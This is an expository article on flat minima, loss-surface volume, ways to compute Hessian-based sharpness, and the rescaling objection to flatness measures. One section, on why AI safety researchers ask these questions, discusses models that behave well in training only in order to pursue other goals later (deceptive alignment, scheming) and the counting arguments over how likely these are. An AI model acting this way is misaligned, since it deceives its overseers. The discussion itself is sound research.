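# Flat minima, basin volume and the reparameterization objection

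## Flat minima, volume and the chance that training finds a solution

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's parameters at which the network fits its training data well and continues to do so when the parameters change slightly. At a sharp minimum, small changes spoil the fit. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed that networks at flat minima do better on new data, and that ordinary training tends to end at flat minima because they occupy more volume in parameter space. If the second idea is right, researchers can estimate how likely training was to find a minimum by measuring its shape. The main difficulty is deciding what "volume" means, because many different parameter settings can produce exactly the same network behaviour, and some of them are flat while others are sharp.

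### Weights, functions and loss

A neural network turns an input, such as an image coded as a list of numbers, into an output, such as a label. It works in layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate of the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(z, 0), keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. The entries of the matrices and vectors are the network's weights. Weight space has one axis for each weight, so each point in it fully specifies one network. The network's function is the map from inputs to outputs that it computes.

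Different weights can give the same function. Suppose a ReLU network has one input x, two weights and the output f(x) = w₂ · max(w₁x, 0). The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give f(x) = max(x, 0), and so does every other pair of positive weights whose product is 1.

Training begins at random weights and lowers the training loss, which measures how badly the network fits its training data. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step on a small random batch of the data, which takes less computation and makes the path noisy. Suppose the small network has a single training example, with input x = 1 and target output 1, and the loss is the squared error. For positive w₁ the loss is then (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. A minimum is a point from which no small move lowers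 the loss. Here the minima form a connected curve, and in large networks they usually form connected surfaces of many dimensions.

Every point on this curve computes the same function, but a slightly larger network can fit the data with different functions. If we add a second hidden unit that is active only at negative inputs, the single training example doesn't constrain it, so the output at negative inputs can be any multiple of x while the loss stays at zero. Real networks have much more of this freedom. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, cites the result that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. A perfect fit to the training data therefore doesn't determine which function the network computes, and the functions that fit differ widely on other inputs.

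### Flatness and the description-length argument

For a model with a single weight, the loss near a minimum at w* is roughly L(w*) + ½h(w − w*)², where h is the second derivative, or curvature, at w*. The loss stays within ε of its value at w* as long as w is within √(2ε/h) of w*, so the weight can move further when the minimum is flatter (h is smaller). For ε = 0.005, the weight can move by 0.1 in either direction if the curvature is 1, but only by 0.01 if it is 100.

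With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the loss surface at that point, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. At the weights (1, 1) of the small network above, the eigenvalue is 4 in the direction perpendicular to the curve of minima and 0 in the direction along it.

The case for flat minima goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), who presented the argument and an algorithm based on it in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. In a 1997 article, they defined a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where the error ..." (quoted in Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*). Under this definition, flatness is the size of a region rather than the curvature at a point.

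Their reason for preferring such regions comes from the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. The 1994 paper starts from a set of weights with acceptable error and considers the largest box around it, with edges parallel to the axes, in which the error stays acceptable. If the box extends a distance Δᵢ either way along the axis of weight i, that weight only has to be specified to a precision of Δᵢ, which takes about −log₂ Δᵢ bits. The description length of the whole network is the sum of these terms, which is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant. A tolerance of 0.1 takes about 3 bits and a tolerance of 0.0001 about 13, so with a thousand weights the wider box needs about 10,000 fewer bits. A network with a short description is simple in this sense, and the principle links simplicity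 to good performance on new data because a short description has little room for the accidents of one training sample.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's algorithm minimizes the training error plus a multiple of this bit count. In one test with 200 noisy training points, they compared ten networks trained this way with ten trained conventionally from the same starting weights. Their networks' test error was 0 to 0.25 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier, while the conventional networks' was 1.10 to 1.37 points above. The result is encouraging, but the problem was tiny. The theory also relies on assumptions, for instance that every minimum of the training error lies close to weights that would be probable if one knew the full relation between inputs and outputs. Dinh and colleagues add that the 1997 derivation assumes a discrete set of functions, among other strong approximations.

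### Two separate claims

The description-length argument does not imply that ordinary training finds flat minima. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had to add a term to the loss to look for them. That SGD tends to find flat minima without such a term is a separate claim, and *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a widespread belief in the later literature.

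The usual support for it comes from how volume scales with dimension. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a low-loss region twice as wide in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume. For a network of a thousand weights, tiny by current standards, that factor is about 10³⁰¹. If training tends even slightly to end in larger regions, differences of this size could outweigh almost everything else.

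Training can end in large, flat regions of the loss surface even when networks there perform worse on new data. Fan and colleagues trained networks on large sets of images, then measured the region around each one using the loss on a small part of the data. These networks sat in small, sharp regions of that loss surface, yet they classified new images far better than networks trained on the small part alone, which sat in large, flat regions. Training on the small part never reached the sharp solutions. In two other tasks, however, Fan and colleagues found that training ended in the smaller regions.

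"Volume hypothesis" usually refers to both claims together: training finds solutions that do well on new data mainly because those solutions fill more of the low-loss part of weight space. But *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines it as a claim about weight space alone, that among weights with zero training error, those with low error on new data fill a large volume. One could accept that claim and still doubt that SGD is more likely to find solutions that fill more volume.

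### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

An argument from "this minimum is flat" to "training was likely to end here" involves four different quantities: the curvature at a point, the volume of a low-loss region, the prior mass of a function, and the probability that training finds that function. Each step from one quantity to the next needs its own conditions.

**Curvature** is measured at a single point in weight space. The Hessian has one eigenvalue for each principal direction, and researchers usually summarize these by the largest or by their sum. Curvature can stand in for volume if the loss stays quadratic out to the chosen cutoff, the calculation uses the curvature in every direction, and no direction is completely flat. The two-weight network fails the last condition because its loss is constant along its curve of minima. A measurement at one point may also be unrepresentative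 because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, flatness can vary a good deal among weights that compute the same function.

**Volume** is a property of a region, here the connected set of weights around a minimum w* whose loss stays below L(w*) + ε. It depends on the cutoff ε and on a reference measure, the rule that fixes how much each part of weight space counts. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates why the measure matters with Bertrand's paradox, in which a "random" chord of a circle has no definite meaning until the sampling procedure is stated. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint.

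Two reference measures are common for networks. The uniform measure counts all parts of weight space equally, and for ReLU networks it can make the volume infinite. The other is the distribution from which training draws its starting weights, typically a bell curve for each weight. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, favour the second in practice. The volume of a region is then the probability that freshly drawn weights land in it. Minus the logarithm of that probability is again a description length, now relative to a stated reference measure instead of a box.

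**Prior mass**, written P(f), belongs to a function. It is the probability that weights drawn from the starting distribution, with no training at all, compute the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(w) = f] p(w) dw

Here p(w) is the density of the starting distribution, M(w) is the function that the weights w compute, and the bracket equals 1 when that function is f and 0 otherwise. In practice, researchers compare functions only on a fixed, finite list of inputs, so f is a list of labels. Zhang and colleagues worked with a network that takes seven binary digits and returns one. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If P(f) were spread evenly over these functions, a sample of 100 million random networks would almost certainly contain no function twice. They could estimate P(f) from a sample of that size only because P(f) is extremely uneven, so some functions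 appear many times.

The volume around one minimum can be larger or smaller than P(f). It may be larger because a cutoff on the training loss constrains the network only on the training data, so the region may include weights that compute quite different functions on other inputs. It may be smaller because the same function usually appears in many separate places in weight space. For example, reordering the n hidden units of a layer gives up to n! copies of the same network. If two functions have equally many copies of equal size, the copies cancel when the functions are compared, but that needs checking. Fan and colleagues similarly point out that a type of solution can dominate because it has many minima, even if each one is small.

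**The probability of being found** is the share of random starts from which training ends at weights that compute a function f. It depends on the training procedure and the training set as well as on f. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimate it in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They draw starting weights, train until the network classifies every training example correctly, record its labels on a test set, and repeat this between 10,000 and a million times. They describe the result as the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to f. With SGD, the same start can lead to different functions depending on the random batches, so the probability is an average over batches as well as starts.

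The corresponding prediction from prior mass is P(f)/P(S) for each function f that fits the training set S, where P(S) is the combined prior mass of all such functions. This ratio is the Bayesian posterior probability of f. It is also the frequency with which f would appear if one drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fit S. Prior mass can stand in for the probability that training finds f if training returns functions at close to these frequencies.

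No definition of volume guarantees that training is more likely to find solutions with larger volume. A tiny low-loss region can sit at the bottom of a wide funnel that most starts roll into, while few starts may reach a broad low plain behind a ridge. Mingard and colleagues expect rough agreement between volume and the chance of being found because posterior probabilities can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so even a search with strong biases of its own would mostly return functions of high prior mass. This argument has force when two functions are a hundred orders of magnitude apart, but very little when they differ by a factor of ten. Scherlis and Belrose think exact agreement is probably false for real networks. They defend a weaker version, in which training selects among separate low-loss regions in proportion to their prior measure, but not among the points within each region.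 Levine, writing in September 2026, calls it a central open question whether the geometry of the loss predicts what gradient descent selects.

### Why people in AI safety ask

Safety researchers want to know whether training will produce an intended or an unintended solution when both fit the training signal. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers the extreme case of a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. It behaves the same in training as a model with the intended goal, so the outcome depends on the inductive bias of training, meaning its tendency to arrive at some well-fitting functions rather than others. One way to guess the outcome is to count the possible solutions of each kind. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument that far more goals would lead a model to scheme like this than to behave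 well for its own sake, though he gives more weight to a looser version. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would rule out learning. In one experiment on four-digit addition with 992 training problems, the number of functions that fit the training data has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of them give wrong answers on other problems, but trained networks do generalize. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, argues that a repaired argument would have to be based on the volume of weight space that leads to scheming, which is much harder to assess than the number of functions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, offer an argument of this kind. They show that when data are limited, the Bayesian posterior can favour a simple, misaligned solution in a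 broad region over a complex, aligned one that fits better. They also acknowledge that SGD need not find the weights that the posterior favours, so their conclusion about training depends on how closely SGD matches the posterior.

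## Computing the sharpness of a trained network

Researchers usually measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, by the sum of its eigenvalues, or by the largest rise in loss within a set distance of the trained weights.

### Three measures

The trace of the Hessian, tr(H), is the sum of its eigenvalues and also the sum of its diagonal entries. Which of two minima counts as sharper can depend on whether sharpness is measured by the trace or by the largest eigenvalue, λmax. Suppose network A's Hessian has one eigenvalue of 50 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.001, while network B's has a thousand eigenvalues of 1. A is sharper by λmax (50 against 1), but B is sharper by trace (1,000 against about 51).

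Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, introduced the third measure because they considered eigenvalues too expensive to compute for large networks. They let each weight wᵢ move by up to r(|wᵢ| + 1) in either direction, which gives a box around the trained weights, and search the box for the highest loss. Their sharpness is

100 × (highest loss in the box − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

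with r set to 0.001 or 0.0005. Dinh and colleagues replace the box with a ball of radius r and drop the factor of 100, which makes the link to the Hessian easy to derive. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so a small move u raises the loss by about ½uᵀHu. If u has components cᵢ along the Hessian's eigenvectors, this equals ½Σλᵢcᵢ². Inside the ball the squares cᵢ² add up to at most r², so the loss rises most when the whole move goes along the top eigenvector. The rise is then ½λmax r², and

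worst-case sharpness ≈ λmax r² / (2(1 + L)).

For an eigenvalue of 50, a radius of 0.01 and a loss of 0.02, the sharpness is 50 × 0.01² / (2 × 1.02), or about 0.00245. The trace measures the average effect of random moves, since adding independent noise of standard deviation σ to every weight raises the loss by about ½σ² tr(H) on average.

Sharpness values for a box and a ball are not comparable, even at the same r. In a network with a million weights, the corners of a box that extends r along each axis are 1,000r from the centre. The loss can rise up to a million times as much there as in the ball.

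The formula also predicts that halving the radius divides the sharpness by four. We can check this against the results of Keskar and colleagues, who trained six combinations of network and dataset in two ways each and measured the sharpness of all twelve at both radii. The average sharpness at the larger radius was between about 1.5 and 5.3 times the average at the smaller one. So even at a radius of a thousandth, either the loss was not reliably quadratic or the search did not reliably find the highest loss within that radius.

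### When the Hessian is too large to store

*Hessian Surgery* (2026) analyses ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 23 million weights. The network's Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take about two million gigabytes to store at four bytes each.

The usual methods only need the product of this matrix with a chosen vector v, so they never build the matrix itself. The product, written Hv, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard method, which takes the dot product of the gradient with v, a single number, and differentiates it with respect to the weights. This takes about as much compute as one or two ordinary gradient computations. For ResNet-50 and 128 images, it took about five seconds on an Apple CPU. In the two-weight network from the previous section,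 every entry of the Hessian at the weights (1, 1) is 2, so v = (1, 0) gives Hv = (2, 2).

Large language models often run on optimized code that cannot compute second derivatives. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) therefore compute the ordinary gradient at w + sv and at w − sv, and divide the difference by 2s. If the step s is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the result. Granziol and Juarev put the best step at 0.001 to 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic, with typical errors around 10⁻⁵, and at about 0.1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, with errors around 10⁻². They used the method on models with up to 100 billion weights.

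Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue by starting with a random vector v and repeatedly replacing it with Hv, rescaled to length 1. Each step multiplies the component of v along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, so v turns toward the top eigenvector and vᵀHv approaches λmax. In the two-weight network, starting from (1, 0) gives the top eigenvector after one step and an estimate of 4, the correct value. If the two largest eigenvalues are 50 and 25, ten steps shrink the component along the second eigenvector about a thousandfold relative to the component along the first. If they are 50 and 49, the same reduction takes about 340 steps. *Flatland* (2026) uses a limit of 100 steps.

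The Lanczos method usually needs fewer Hessian-vector products because it uses all the earlier vectors instead of only the latest. It condenses them into a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian. Rounding errors can make it return the same eigenvalue several times. The version in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) limits this by removing each new vector's overlap with all the earlier ones.

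To estimate the trace, one draws a vector v with random entries of +1 or −1 and averages vᵀHv over many draws. The off-diagonal terms Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ average to zero, and each diagonal term Hᵢᵢvᵢ² equals Hᵢᵢ, so the average approaches the trace. In the two-weight network, vᵀHv is 8 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 0 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the average is 4. *FAM* (2023) cites a proof that entries of ±1 give the estimate its lowest variance, and *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) uses 100 such vectors.

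Computing the worst-case measure requires a search for the highest loss in an allowed region around the trained weights. *Wide-minima Density Hypothesis and the Explore-Exploit Learning Rate Schedule* (2020) computes Keskar and colleagues' measure with projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly steps uphill and pulls the weights back whenever they leave the region. The search should start slightly away from the trained weights, since the gradient at an exact minimum is zero. Keskar and colleagues allowed only ten steps of a related method because each evaluation of the full loss took a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues ran SGD uphill for ten passes through the data and checked that the maximum had stopped changing. Any such search gives a lower bound on the true maximum, so stopping it early makes a network look flatter than it is.

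Some substitutes for λmax take less computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, find the smallest step along the current training update that raises the loss, and divide 2 by that step size. This takes five or six loss evaluations, and they applied it to models with up to 7 billion weights. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the result is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed λmax but can be far below it. In their small image classifiers trained on the full dataset, it stayed almost constant early in training while λmax was rising. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates sharpness by perturbing the weights. The estimate closely followed λmax in a language model with 14 million weights, which is weak evidence about models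 hundreds of times larger. Granziol and Juarev's method would now allow the same check on those larger models.

### Choosing what to measure

λmax is the natural choice for questions about training stability, because it limits the step size that gradient descent can use. It is a poor guide to the size of a region, since one steep direction says little about millions of others. Around their sharper minima, Keskar and colleagues found that the loss rose steeply only in a small subspace, for example 5% of the dimensions. The trace covers all directions, but volume depends on the product of the eigenvalues rather than their sum.

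A very small radius keeps the sharpness measure closely tied to the Hessian. A larger one measures how the loss behaves at the distances that matter for a low-loss region with a realistic cutoff, and some evidence suggests that this is more informative. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, perturbed each weight in proportion to its size. They took pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and smaller weights, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between test and training loss. For one image classifier without normalization layers, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when they used the Hessian trace at a point, and in 3.4% when they used the average rise in loss under large perturbations. Switching between the trace and the top eigenvalue usually mattered much less than changing the radius.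 A larger radius did not help in every case, and no version of the measure worked well for one wide network.

The trace of the Hessian on a random batch is correct on average, but the top eigenvalue is too high on average, because the direction of highest curvature differs between batches and averaging over them lowers the maximum. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) therefore recommends using all the training images or a sufficiently large subset. For large language models, a single batch is still usual. When comparing models, it helps to use the same batches for all of them, as in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026).

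The loss has to be smooth, so the share of misclassified examples can't be used, because it changes in jumps and its derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Sharpness also depends on whether the loss includes a penalty on large weights. A penalty of (γ/2)‖w‖² adds γ to every eigenvalue, so with a million weights and γ = 0.0001 it adds only 0.0001 to λmax but 100 to the trace. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, also affects the result because it uses statistics of the current batch during training and stored averages afterwards. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, found that switching between the two modes greatly changed how sharpness compared across networks.

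### Sharpness keeps changing after the labels have settled

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on 500 digit images until it classified them all correctly, at epoch 140. They then trained it for another 1,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Its sharpness kept falling, although its classifications of the training and test images stayed the same.

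Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, explain why sharpness can fall as a network trained with cross-entropy becomes more confident. With two classes, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct label. This factor multiplies the main part of the Hessian, and it shrinks as p approaches 1. Suppose p is 0.99 on every training example and we double the weights of the final layer. Every output doubles, p rises to about 0.9999, and the factor falls almost a hundredfold. The rest of the main part grows at most fourfold, so the network looks more than twenty times flatter, even though it assigns exactly the same labels.

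Comparing the sharpness of two networks is only fair at a comparable stage of training. Zhang and colleagues measured at the first epoch with zero training error. Measuring at equal training loss would control for confidence more directly. Without such a control, sharpness can change even when training has not found a different kind of minimum. In Granziol's results for logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, a stronger penalty on large weights raised λmax from 12.26 to 15.84 while accuracy on held-out images rose from 93.48% to 94.08%. The loss of this model is convex and has no separate minima.

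### Negative and near-zero eigenvalues

At an exact minimum, no eigenvalue is negative. Training seldom reaches one, and with cross-entropy and perfectly classified data it cannot, because larger outputs always lower the loss further. Negative eigenvalues are therefore common, though usually small. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports a largest eigenvalue of about 2.8 and a smallest of about −0.005 while training was stuck on a plateau, and the smallest became positive once training had converged. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) found that the sum of the negative eigenvalues grew in proportion to the remaining training loss in a network with 6,220 weights. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) found that negative curvature was small relative to λmax in language models too.

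Near-zero eigenvalues have another cause, which longer training would not remove. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the typical Hessian of a trained network as having a few large eigenvalues and a broad mass near zero. They attribute a cluster of exact zeros to directions in which the weights can change without changing the function. Granziol estimates that at least 96% of the eigenvalues are at or near zero for VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 million weights.

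These small eigenvalues hardly affect λmax, but negative ones cancel positive ones in the trace. They are also hard to measure, because an error of 10⁻², typical for bfloat16, is larger in magnitude than an eigenvalue of −0.005 and can hide its sign. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers typically keep only some of the positive eigenvalues, which is a serious omission if the aim is to estimate volume.

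If training stops before reaching a minimum, the loss also still has a slope, which the worst-case measure counts as sharpness. With λmax = 50 and r = 0.01, curvature raises the loss by 0.0025, and a gradient of length 0.1 can add up to 0.001. Shrinking the radius makes the problem worse, because at r = 0.001 the slope can add 0.0001, four times the curvature's contribution. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem in their finite-radius version of the top eigenvalue by adding the loss changes at opposite points, w + u and w − u, so that the slope's contributions cancel.

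### Curvature at a point and loss over a distance

Even at an exact minimum, the Hessian may not predict the loss farther away. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), the quadratic formula gives a worst-case rise in loss of 0.02 at radius 0.1, and the true value is 0.0214. At radius 1, the formula gives 2 and the true value is 3.66.

The disagreement can also go the other way. Granziol and Juarev prove that curvature measured over a finite distance is a weighted average of the curvature at the points in between, with the most weight at the centre. For a single parameter w with the loss ½w² + 0.001 sin(100w), the curvature at a point can be anything from −9 to 11, depending on where the point falls in the ripples created by the sine term. The curvature measured over a distance of 1 either way is always within 0.004 of 1. The ripples are too shallow to affect the size of the region where the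 loss is below, say, 0.1, so the finite measurement is the better guide to volume here.

ReLU networks have a related problem. The slope of a ReLU changes abruptly at zero, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so the Hessian at a point doesn't capture the changes in slope that occur when a finite perturbation switches units on or off. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is one reason gradient descent on ReLU networks sometimes becomes unstable slightly before λmax reaches the predicted limit.

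## Testing a measure by rescaling the weights

Two networks that compute the same function make the same predictions on new data, so if a measure of flatness gives them different values, the difference cannot explain how well they perform. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues used this to test the common measures. They rescaled the weights of a ReLU network without changing its function, and proved that this can raise the top eigenvalue, the trace and the worst-case sharpness of almost any minimum. They also proved that the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume.

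### Why rescaling leaves the function alone

For any positive number α, max(αz, 0) = α · max(z, 0), so multiplying the input of a ReLU by α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by α therefore multiplies that layer's outputs by α, and dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels the change. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, has the same property. A sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, lacks it because doubling its input doesn't double its output.

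A layer's biases, the numbers it adds after multiplying by its matrix, must be scaled by the same factor as the signal they are added to. In a deep network, that factor is the product of the factors for all the layers up to and including that one.

Rescaling also works on one hidden unit at a time. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes multiplying a single unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. A layer of 1,000 hidden units therefore allows 1,000 independent rescalings. Cheng and colleagues point out that there are other ways to change a large network's weights without changing its function, so a measure that passes the rescaling test may still fail for another reason.

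### What rescaling does to the Hessian

Suppose we multiply the first layer of a two-layer network by 10 and divide the second by 10. A first-layer weight now has to move ten times as far to have the same effect on the function, so the slope of the loss in that layer is divided by 10 and the curvature by 100. In the second layer, the slope is multiplied by 10 and the curvature by 100.

For a general α, let w₁ and w₂ stand for all the weights of the two layers. Differentiating L(w₁, w₂) = L(αw₁, w₂/α) twice gives

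H(αw₁, w₂/α) = D · H(w₁, w₂) · D

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for every first-layer weight and α for every second-layer weight. Hessian entries for two first-layer weights shrink by α², entries for two second-layer weights grow by α², and entries for one weight from each layer stay the same.

The smallest example is the two-weight network from the first section, with weights a and b and output b · max(0, ax). Its single training example has x = 1 and target 1. The loss is half the squared error, which keeps the numbers simple and equals ½(ab − 1)² for positive a. Its second derivatives are b² with respect to a, a² with respect to b, and 2ab − 1 with respect to both. At a minimum, ab = 1, so the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. Its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other equals the trace, a² + b².

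The following weights all compute max(x, 0):

| a | b | Top eigenvalue | Rise in a that brings the loss to 0.005 | Rise in b that brings the loss to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000.0001 | 10 | 0.001 |

Between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the sharpness grows fiftyfold while the function stays the same.

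It cannot fall in the same way, because a² + b² is never below 2 when ab = 1. *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) studies the same problem for a chain of d layers with one weight each and no ReLU. With the halved loss, the top eigenvalue is the sum of 1/wᵢ² over the layers, which is smallest, at d, when every weight has size 1. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) derives the sharpness of the flattest minimum of such chains for general data.

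The trace has a similar lower bound in larger networks. If the two layers contribute T₁ and T₂ to the trace, rescaling changes it to T₁/α² + α²T₂, which is never less than 2√(T₁T₂). Rescaling can therefore make a flat minimum arbitrarily sharp, but it cannot reduce the trace of a sharp one below this bound. It produces sharp minima that perform well on new data, which refutes the claim that sharp minima must perform badly. Because it does not produce flat minima that perform badly, it leaves open whether flat minima tend to perform well.

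### The theorems on sharpness

The theorem on the top eigenvalue assumes only that the Hessian at the minimum is not all zeros. Since no eigenvalue is negative at a minimum, the trace is positive, and so is at least one diagonal entry. Suppose this entry is 0.5 and belongs to a first-layer weight. Rescaling with α = 0.01 raises it to 5,000. The top eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it is at least 5,000, and a smaller α would raise this bound further. If the entry belongs to the second layer, a large α has the same effect. The trace is at least as large as the top eigenvalue, so it grows too.

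Rescaling can also reverse a ranking of networks by top eigenvalue. Suppose network A performs badly on new data and has a top eigenvalue of 50, while network B performs well and has a top eigenvalue of 10. Some rescaled copy of B has a top eigenvalue above 50 but performs exactly as well as B.

Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling a deep network can make many curvatures large at once, so the problem remains even for a measure that tolerates a few steep directions and looks at the whole spectrum. They divide every layer except the one with the fewest weights by β, and multiply that smallest layer by the factor that cancels these changes. This multiplies curvatures by β² in every layer except the smallest. If the Hessian has R nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, a large enough β makes at least R − m eigenvalues exceed any chosen value. The proof uses inequalities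 for the eigenvalues of a product of matrices, which imply that the m weights in the smallest layer can keep at most m eigenvalues from growing.

For example, suppose R is 5,000, m is 100 and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 0.01. Setting β = 100 then makes at least 4,900 eigenvalues 100 or more. In a ten-layer network, however, the smallest layer's weights have to grow by a factor of 100⁹, or 10¹⁸. The theorem also gives no guarantee when the smallest layer has at least R weights, as in the two-weight network, where R and m are both 1. Biases can reduce the number of eigenvalues that rescaling can control.

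For worst-case sharpness in a ball of radius r, the proof shrinks the first layer until its weight vector has length r. The ball then contains a point where the whole first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The highest loss in the ball is therefore at least that of the best constant function. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that loss is ln 10, or about 2.3.

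In the two-weight network with r = 0.1, the highest loss in the ball around (1, 1) is about 0.011. The ball around (0.1, 10) contains (0, 10), where the loss is 0.5. At (0.01, 100), raising a by 0.1 gives an output of 11 and a loss of 50. The box that Keskar and colleagues use extends at least r along every axis, so it contains the ball, and the argument applies to their original measure too.

### Sharpness in random subspaces

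Keskar and colleagues also searched for the highest loss using only combinations of 100 random directions, to avoid being misled by a high loss that occurs in only a tiny part of weight space. At the larger of their two radii, networks trained on large batches were still 12 to 84 times as sharp as networks trained on small ones.

Dinh and colleagues report that they could not show a similar problem with sharpness in random subspaces. Their argument for the ball does not apply, because 100 random directions will almost never combine into the exact move that sets a whole layer to zero. But this measure also changes under rescaling, at least for small radii. The average curvature along a random direction is the trace divided by the number of weights, and rescaling can raise the trace without limit. In the two-weight network, the average is 1 at (1, 1) and about 50 at (10, 0.1).

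The theorems show that differences in the balance between layers could produce a gap like the one Keskar and colleagues measured. They don't show that rescaling explains that gap, which came from networks trained in the ordinary way.

### Why the low-loss region is infinite

The two-weight network also shows why volume fails as a measure. With a cutoff of ε = 0.005, the low-loss region is the strip where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. At a given a, the strip is 0.2/a wide in the b direction. Its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is 0.2 · ln 10, or about 0.46. The stretch from 10 to 100 is ten times as long and a tenth as wide, so it adds another 0.46. Every further factor of ten adds the same amount, so the total area is infinite.

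The general proof starts with a small box of low-loss weights around the minimum. Rescaling moves the box to other weights with the same losses and multiplies its volume by α to the power n₁ − n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If the first layer has 100 weights and the second has 10, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume by 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. Repeating this makes the volume arbitrarily large. If the layers have equally many weights, the volume stays the same, but a large enough α moves the box so far that it no longer overlaps its old position. Repeating the move gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume. They all belong to one connected region because α can change continuously from each box to the next.

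Every minimum of a ReLU network, except those where all the weights in a layer are zero, therefore has a low-loss region of infinite volume. If flatness means the volume of this region under the uniform measure, all these minima are equally flat. A reference measure that gives little weight to very large weights, such as the distribution used to initialize the network, can make the volume finite.

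The box in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1994 paper has a different weakness. It is centred on one set of weights, so its volume depends on which set we choose to represent the function. In the example with 100 and 10 weights, if we double the first-layer weights and halve the second-layer weights, each first-layer weight needs one bit less and each second-layer weight needs one bit more. This shortens the description by 90 bits without changing the function.

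### Changing the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues make a separate argument about changing coordinates, which applies to any model, with or without ReLU. Rescaling moves to another point in the same weight space and leaves the loss function unchanged. A change of coordinates describes the same network with different numbers, so the weight space and the loss function on it both change. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, call the first case symmetry and the second reparametrization. Others often use "reparameterization" for both.

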